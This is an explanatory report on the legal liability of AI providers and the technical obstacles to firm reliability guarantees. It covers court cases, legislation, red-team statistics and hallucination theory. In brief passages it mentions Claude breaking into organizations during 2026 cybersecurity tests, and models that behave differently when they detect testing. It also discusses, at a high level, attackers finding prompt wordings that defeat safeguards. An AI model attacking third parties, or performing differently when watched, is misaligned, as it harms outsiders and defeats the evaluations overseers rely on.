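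California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns parts of these voluntary policies into law. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Publishing a report three weeks after launch, as Google did in 2025, could now break the law.

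Under SB 53, a company can still change its framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The company must follow its current framework, but the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. To find out whether California can enforce one of Anthropic's promises, a reader therefore has to check which document contains it.

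The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. One way to show that they have done so is to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter calls for companies to write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act. Fines can reach the higher of €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, much more than under California's law.

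The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, though it sets December and January deadlines for auditors and internal controls. Five of its six signatories, all but SpaceX, had also signed the 2023 commitments. The five scored between 50% (Nvidia) and 83% (OpenAI) in the audit of those commitments.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that such commitments should be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results. The accord's deadlines are more precise than anything in the 2023 text, and an auditor can examine security measures that a company has good reason to keep secret. An audit could therefore distinguish companies that protect their model weights without disclosing how from those that don't protect them, which the 2023 study couldn't do. But none of the first deadlines requires anyone to publish an auditor's findings.

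Amodei wants the law to go further by requiring audits and evaluators inside the companies, and by limiting how quickly AI can help build its successors. Nolan reports that Amodei suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

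## What courts and legislators have made of the disclaimers

Laws such as California's SB 53 let a state fine a provider, but they do not compensate the people a model harms. Those people have to bring their own claims, and the provider will usually cite its terms in response. How far the terms protect it depends on the kind of claim and who brings it.

### Five kinds of claim

A disclaimer can work as a contract term, which limits the rights of people who agreed to it. It can also work as a warning, which affects what a reader could reasonably believe. A warning can therefore matter even when the person suing never agreed to any terms.

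Disclaimers protect a provider most when a customer sues for breach of contract, because a provider that never promised correct answers doesn't breach the contract by giving a wrong one.

Consumer law gives people some rights that a contract can't remove. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a digital service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. A company can fall short of that standard only if it tells the consumer about the particular shortfall and the consumer separately agrees to it, so a general "as is" clause probably isn't enough. Regulators can also act against misleading advertising. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized a settlement in which DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its advertising of a "robot lawyer".

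States can sue too, and a user's agreement to arbitrate doesn't bind them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the allegations resemble claims that Meta had recently settled.

Someone suing a company for negligence has to show that it owed them a duty of care and harmed them through carelessness. Many American states let a company exclude liability to its customers for ordinary negligence, though usually not for gross negligence. The exclusion doesn't bind people who aren't customers, but the company can still deny that it owed them a duty. OpenAI does this in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says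 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Product liability claims pose the greatest legal risk to a provider, because a claimant may not have to prove carelessness and contract terms rarely block a claim for injury. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a case about faulty brakes, California's Supreme Court held that a car dealer's contractual limits on its liability were irrelevant to a strict liability claim. However, American product liability law generally does not cover purely financial loss.

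A person who sues for defamation has often never used the product that produced the false statement, so the contract is usually irrelevant, though a warning may still matter.

| Claim | Who can usually bring it | Effect of a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The customer | Strong: it can remove the promise or cap the payment |
| Consumer law | Consumers, regulators and states | Weak: some rights survive whatever the contract says |
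| Negligence | Anyone to whom the company owed a duty of care | Can block or limit a customer's claim, but not a stranger's |
| Product liability | Anyone the product injured | A contract term rarely blocks an injury claim; a clear warning may help show that the product was not defective |
| Defamation | The person or company described | A term doesn't bind a stranger, but a warning may affect whether readers took the statement as fact |

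### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a gun rights group's lawsuit against a state official. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. When he then gave it a link, it said it could not open documents on the internet. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway, which falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that Riehl found within an hour and a half that this was untrue.

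Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. She gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim.

First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT invented things, and he had seen several warnings. OpenAI stated in a filing that a notice below the text box said ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and that Walters had also agreed to the terms of use.

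Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, as the stricter test for public figures requires. He argued that releasing a product known to produce false statements was negligent in itself. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

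Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks little can be learned from the ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* because the claim was so weak, but he points out that if warnings are enough to defeat defamation claims, cases like this one will fail. The judge, however, relied on both the warnings and what this reader knew, so it remains unclear whether the warnings would have been enough if the reader had believed the story. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that warnings may become less effective as people come to trust AI more.

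*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may test this. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the solar company alleges that customers canceled contracts after reading Google's false AI-generated claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. If the company can prove that, it will have shown that readers believed the claim and that it lost business as a result. Walters lacked both believing readers and losses.

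### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. In January 2026, people who typed a German publisher's name and accepted Google's suggested search term "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") got an overview that began by confirming the suspicion. According to the overview, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages connected it to them.

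The publisher complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred the publisher to an online form. More than three weeks later, it asked for further information. On 28 May the Regional Court of Munich I ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

In LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), the judges treated the AI overview as Google's own statement. A list of links only helps people find what others have written, but the overview had its own wording, structure and advice, and contained claims that appeared in none of its sources. Google alone controlled the AI, and the company could have compared the overview with the linked pages.

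Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that a person who makes a false statement is still liable even if readers could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people read without turning to the article. They also noted that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link, which is awkward for any provider that advertises a time-saving product and tells customers to verify its output.

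| | Walters v. OpenAI | The Munich case |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the false statement | One journalist, who didn't believe it | Potentially anyone who made the search |
| Warnings | Repeated, on screen and in the terms | None in the overview, according to the judges |
| Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes, at least negligence | No, not for an order to stop |
| What the claimant wanted | Money | An order to stop |
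| Stage | Judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 | Interim injunction in May 2026; not final |

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges awarded no damages and did not decide whether a prominent warning on the overview would have changed the outcome, but their reasoning about headlines suggests that small print would not have. Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal.

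Four days after the Munich ruling, the Regional Court of Berlin II reached a different result when a perfume company objected to AI Overviews that suggested cheaper "scent twins" of its products. The court held that Google had not used the company's trademarks in its own advertising, because users would see the text as a summary of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) gives a good reason to think the rulings are compatible: the Berlin overview largely matched its sources and linked each statement to one, while the main accusation in the Munich overview was made up. If so, an inaccurate summary exposes a provider to more liability than an accurate one, even when both look the same to users.

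### Starbuck v. Google

Robert Starbuck, an American activist, complained to Google several times from December 2023 that its AI was spreading falsehoods about him. He then sued over 22 later outputs, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case.

That ruling, the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), is procedural. The judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Google also mentioned its disclaimer, but Starbuck's complaint had not discussed one.

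Some of the evidence may not hold up at trial. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him. Google replied that he can't claim that the AI invents facts and also rely on its count. His repeated complaints are more useful to him because they may help show that Google knew about the problem. Walters, by contrast, never asked OpenAI for a correction.

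### A deployer's liability: Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't allow retroactive claims, as another page of its website explained, and it refused to pay.

In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Unlike the rulings in *Starbuck* and Munich, this was a final finding of liability with an award of money. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

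Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the tribunal member summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada also referred to its contract terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part, so the case provides little evidence about whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

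The case was against Air Canada as the deployer, not whoever supplied the chatbot. Air Canada could recover the money it had to pay from a supplier only if their contract allowed it. For a deployer that builds on OpenAI's or Anthropic's API, the disclaimers and liability caps make recovery unlikely.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the service's characters. She also sued Google, which had links to the company and its founders.

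Product liability law developed for physical objects, and American courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas, such as those in a book. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as inadequate age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

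Her ruling let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. It suggests that someone injured by a deployer's product might sue the foundation model provider directly, regardless of the contract between the two companies.

As in *Starbuck*, the judge decided only that the case could go ahead. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI's existential legal crisis*, write that chatbots "are being treated as products, not speech". Conway's ruling supports a narrower version of that claim. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design, but a wrong answer about a medicine is closer to the content of a book, and her distinction leaves unclear whether it would count as a product defect.

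Some newer claims fall in this uncertain area. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* quotes a legal expert who expects the court to ask whether the product was defective or the customer misused it, and whether a blanket warning that AI makes mistakes is sufficient.

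### Terms of service as a defense: Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability.

In its answer to the complaint that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18, prohibit using the service for self-harm, and make users accept that they use it at their sole risk. By the end of 2025, no judge had ruled on whether these terms protected OpenAI.

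The defense is stronger against negligence claims than against strict liability claims. In California, a valid waiver by someone who later dies can defeat a negligence claim by relatives, so it isn't enough for the parents to reply that they never agreed to the terms. But under *Vandermark* a waiver does not defeat a strict liability claim, so the terms would give OpenAI much less protection if courts treat ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen how Adam misused the product, but this would be difficult because OpenAI anticipated this use and prohibited it in its own rules.

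Adam's age is another problem for the defense, since California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that a proposed class action over children's data, filed in October 2026 on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16, alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors. If a court agreed, OpenAI might be unable to rely on those terms against its most vulnerable users.

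Warnings can even help a claimant. VandeHei and Allen point out that product liability often depends on whether a company could foresee the harm, and AI companies have described the dangers of their products in unusual detail. Their lawyers may therefore advise them to disclose less. The companies will reply that these descriptions show they took the risks seriously, an argument that worked for OpenAI in *Walters*.

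### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU legislation has answered the question that *Garcia* left open. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

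An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, which would help someone who cannot examine a model's internal workings.

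The directive bars companies from using a contract to limit or exclude this liability toward the injured person, but companies can still agree among themselves who will ultimately bear the cost.

Suppose the hospital with the AI note-taking tool were in France and a patient was injured because the tool recorded fifty milligrams instead of fifteen. The patient could sue the vendor, and also the provider if its model was a defective component. The provider's disclaimer to the vendor would not affect the patient's claim. The doctor's failure to check the note would not reduce what the patient could recover either, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else also contributed to the damage. But if the vendor had to pay, its contract with the provider could still prevent it from recovering the money from the provider.

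Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property and data used exclusively for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss, or breaches of privacy and discrimination on their own. A business that loses $5 million because a model quotes the wrong price can't claim under it, and neither can a consumer who loses savings by following bad investment advice. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

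The preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper that had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information of the same kind. The claimant could reply that the software generated the advice rather than just carrying it as the newspaper did, so the wrong answer is a malfunction. The patient in the example has a stronger case than someone who followed a chatbot's health tip, because a tool meant to record what a doctor said has plainly failed if it records something else.

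### Proposals in the United States

American legislators have mostly proposed laws rather than passed them, but California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. It prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like Air Canada's, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

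US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their own liability in contracts with deployers, who currently bear most of the risk.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer and reported that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability rule would matter in cases like the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The organizations that Claude attacked were not customers in those tests, so no disclaimer applied to them, but under ordinary negligence law they would still have to prove that Anthropic was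 careless.

Other senators want to go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

### The debate over strict liability

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a person who keeps a tiger and is responsible for anyone it hurts.

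One argument for applying this rule to AI is that negligence is too hard to prove. The claimant has to show what a careful company would have done, and the provider holds most of the evidence. The standard may also depend on what the industry normally does. Goldman observes that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets that standard itself, so it will probably always meet it.

Another argument for strict liability is that it gives providers a reason to reduce harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. For example, a provider might take every reasonable precaution with an AI feature that earns $2 million a year in profit, but whose remaining errors cost other people $3 million. Under negligence law, the provider would owe nothing and keep the feature running. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million a year, so it would have to improve the feature, charge more or withdraw it.

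In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that a company would be liable if it hired people to write inaccurate summaries, and that excusing it when an AI writes them would reward it for replacing people. He calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high unless every search produces an AI summary. He accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but even a small harmful fraction would affect many people who never agreed to Google's terms.

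The same example shows the main objection. If users get 5 cents of benefit from each answer beyond what they pay, the feature is worth $7 million a year to the provider and its users and causes $3 million in harm. Withdrawing it would leave society $4 million worse off. The judge in *Walters* had a similar concern, that a company could not run a large language model if it were liable for every error.

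Another objection is that the provider may not be the best party to prevent the harm. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends a result in which someone defamed by ChatGPT would probably lose a suit against OpenAI but have a better chance against a newspaper that printed the falsehood. That result makes sense when a professional checks the output before anyone else sees it, but it doesn't help the publisher in Munich, because Google showed the accusation directly to the public.

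Kahn's article also raises the possibility that strict liability might not work, might restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that gives a model away has no revenue to pay claims and little control over how people use the model. A provider liable for what its customers do with a model has a reason to stop selling access and sell the finished product itself, so that it can control the risks and keep the profit.

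Strict liability also leaves the claimant to prove causation, which is often the hardest part of a case about advice that a person chose to follow. A claimant who wins can collect only if the company is able to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and a major cyberattack could cost more than even a large provider owns. Legislators could require companies to carry insurance, but that would work only if insurers were willing to sell it.

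## Technical reasons why firm guarantees are hard to give

A court can make a provider pay for an error after it happens, but a provider that offers a guarantee has to define in advance what counts as an error and estimate how often it will have to pay. Both tasks are much harder for a foundation model than for most software.

### Defining a good answer

A specification is an exact description of what a system must do. For a program that sorts a list, one sentence is enough: the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Anyone can check a result against that sentence, and a programmer can often prove that the program always meets it.

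Nobody has precisely defined "a good answer to any request". To prove theorems about false answers in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) had to replace the real world with an artificial one in which every question has exactly one correct output. They note that formally defining meaning in the real world is still an open problem.

Even a simple request can lack a clear standard for judging the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Someone who saw only the question and the answer could not detect the misunderstanding.

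A provider that can't specify a good result can still make some promises. Lawyers and surgeons can't specify one either, so they promise reasonable care. A contract could also leave the judgment to people, as in the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. And although a provider can't write a standard that covers every request, it can usually write one for a single kind of task, such as reading the totals on invoices.

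### The rule of three

Once the parties agree on what counts as a failure, they need to know how often it happens. Suppose a model fails each request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* test requests without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, a tester can set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

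*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, it takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

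At one cent per trial, three million trials would cost $30,000, which any large provider could afford. But some agents' attempts at freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $150 each. Three million attempts at that price would cost $450 million, and someone would have to judge every result.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no failures should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose a provider believes a fix halved the rate of some harm, and a critic believes it had no effect. The tester runs AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and the model refuses them all. The table shows the factor by which this result multiplies the odds that the provider is right. A factor of 1 would mean the test provided no evidence.

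| Rate of the harm before the fix | Improvement in the odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times |

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, uses these figures partly to defend benchmarks, since the figures show that a modest test is enough for common harms. For rare harms, a larger test helps little. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds if the harm is rarer than about one in 70,000.

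### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

Testers can run fewer trials if they assume more. In Kaur's example, an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. But testers rarely know those two percentages.

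Failures tend to cluster in certain kinds of request, so *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests those kinds more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling. Five nines means a success rate of 99.999%, which allows 10 failures per million requests, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers a case where 2,000 runs typically produce no failures. By the rule of three, this shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 670. The paper's method reverses the effect of fine-tuning until the failure is common enough to count, then calculates back to the rate in the actual model. The estimate depends on the assumption that the failure changes smoothly between the altered model and the actual one.

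### Attackers and changing use

The rule of three also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of real ones, but attackers deliberately write unusual requests. Suppose three million ordinary requests produce no failure, and an attacker then finds a wording that works half the time. In ten attempts, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. The test result is still correct for ordinary users, but it doesn't predict the failure rate for an attacker who searches for such a wording, or for anyone the attacker shares it with.

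Honest customers can also break the assumption by sending new kinds of requests. If these soon make up 1% of a deployer's requests, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them, the overall failure rate will be at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit the test established. Any update to the model raises the same problem, because the three million trials were run on the old version.

The trials must also be independent. A test that rewords each of 3,000 questions 1,000 times has three million prompts but may reveal little more than the original 3,000 would. Even a perfectly representative set of prompts gives misleading results if the model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

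*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict how risks grow when a model handles far more requests than its testers tried. The forecasts work best when past requests resemble future ones, so the paper suggests updating them while the model is in use. That would help a provider notice a growing risk, but to give a guarantee, the provider has to state a limit on the risk in advance.

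This is the most serious of the statistical problems for safety, because there will be attackers wherever someone stands to gain from causing harm. It matters much less to a company that uses a model to read invoices from the same suppliers every month.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a task. Suppose it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is:

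0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

To have a 99% chance, it could make only about one mistake in 100,000 steps.

The calculation is too pessimistic for most work, because an agent can check what it has done. If a check catches 99% of the mistakes and the agent redoes those steps correctly, about one mistake remains in every 100,000 steps. The chance of completing the task then rises from 37% to 99%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. MAKER treated each move as a separate problem, asked for several answers and chose one by vote.

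Voting can greatly improve reliability. Suppose each vote is right 99.9% of the time and the first move to get three votes wins. A wrong move can win only if at least three of the first five votes are wrong, which happens about once in 100 million moves. The system would then have a 99% chance of solving the whole puzzle, but almost no chance if it used only one vote per move.

The puzzle suits this method because every move has one objectively correct answer. Voting also requires mistakes to be somewhat random, so it would not have corrected most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam. An agent can't undo sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, so such actions have to be checked beforehand.

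### Why models invent facts

Providers first train a model to imitate a vast collection of text, which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, then makes it more useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models start inventing facts in the first stage for statistical reasons and continue after the second because of how developers grade them.

Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier job of judging whether a statement is valid. If a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it can't reliably write true ones either. For a base model trained on text without errors, they show that:

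err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's output that is wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of statements the model misjudges in an "Is it valid?" test, where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements.
- δ measures miscalibration: how far the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts differs from their actual frequency.

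In words, the model writes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements, minus two corrections that are usually small.

Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training text. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the model can only give each date a probability of 1 in 365. This is just below the threshold of 1 in 364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes err_iiv 50%. In this case δ is zero, so:

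err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1 ÷ 364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

That agrees with common sense, since a random guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues also show how to estimate the number of such gaps. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many similar facts probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

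The theory applies best to arbitrary facts like these, which follow no pattern. Other mistakes come from a weak model, and a better one can avoid them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Reasoning can't help a model work out a birthday that wasn't in its training data, though a web search might find it.

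### Declining to answer

According to Kalai and colleagues, invented facts are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that never invents anything because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in the same way, but most tests reward guessing. Of the 10 popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model how confident it must be, *t*, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect to score:

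0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

It does better by declining, which scores zero.

OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, attributes much of the problem to public leaderboards. But OpenAI decides what to reward in its own training, so it doesn't have to wait for the leaderboards to change.

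A model that declines to answer some questions still gets others wrong, as OpenAI's SimpleQA results showed. A provider could more easily guarantee a low error rate on the questions its model does answer, but customers might have to accept many more unanswered questions.

### Whether invention is unavoidable in principle

Xu and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They use a diagonal argument to conclude that every model is wrong about infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data. They number every possible model and every possible question, then define the correct answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as anything other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a variation on the argument extends this to infinitely many questions.

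The proof shows that such a set of truths exists, but that set may be nothing like the facts people ask about. The proof also allows only one correct output for each question, so a model that replies "I don't know" still usually counts as hallucinating.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains the errors people see. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than the Bible would fail on infinitely many questions, but people would almost never ask one. They prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small given enough good training data, though that data may not exist for facts such as an obscure person's birthday.

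The two theorems are compatible. They rule out a promise that a model will never be wrong about anything, but not a promise that it will rarely be wrong.

### Different answers to the same prompt

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers.

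Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding the sum drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward builds on that choice.

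The same prompt can get different answers because providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the service is. Customers can often fix the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this doesn't control the batches. Changing the number or version of the chips can also alter an answer, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

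Engineers know how to fix this. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order stays the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to adopt the method, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still describes the variation as a practical problem.

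A provider could guarantee the same answer to the same prompt if it kept the model, software and chips unchanged and its customers accepted slower service. This would help a deployer trace faults, but the model would also repeat its mistakes, and rewording a prompt slightly could still change the answer.

### Proving that a system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, which can cover every case rather than only those that someone tests. The approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what must not happen. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The world model can leave out details that don't matter for safety, but should err on the side of caution.

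Suppose a hospital uses AI to control a drug pump, and specifies that a patient must never receive more than 15 milligrams an hour. The world model describes the pump and the strength of the drug, and the verifier proves that the AI will never exceed the limit. A nurse then loads a bag of double strength, so when the AI sets the pump to deliver 15 milligrams an hour, the patient gets 30. The proof contains no mistake, but it relied on a world model in which the drug was half as strong.

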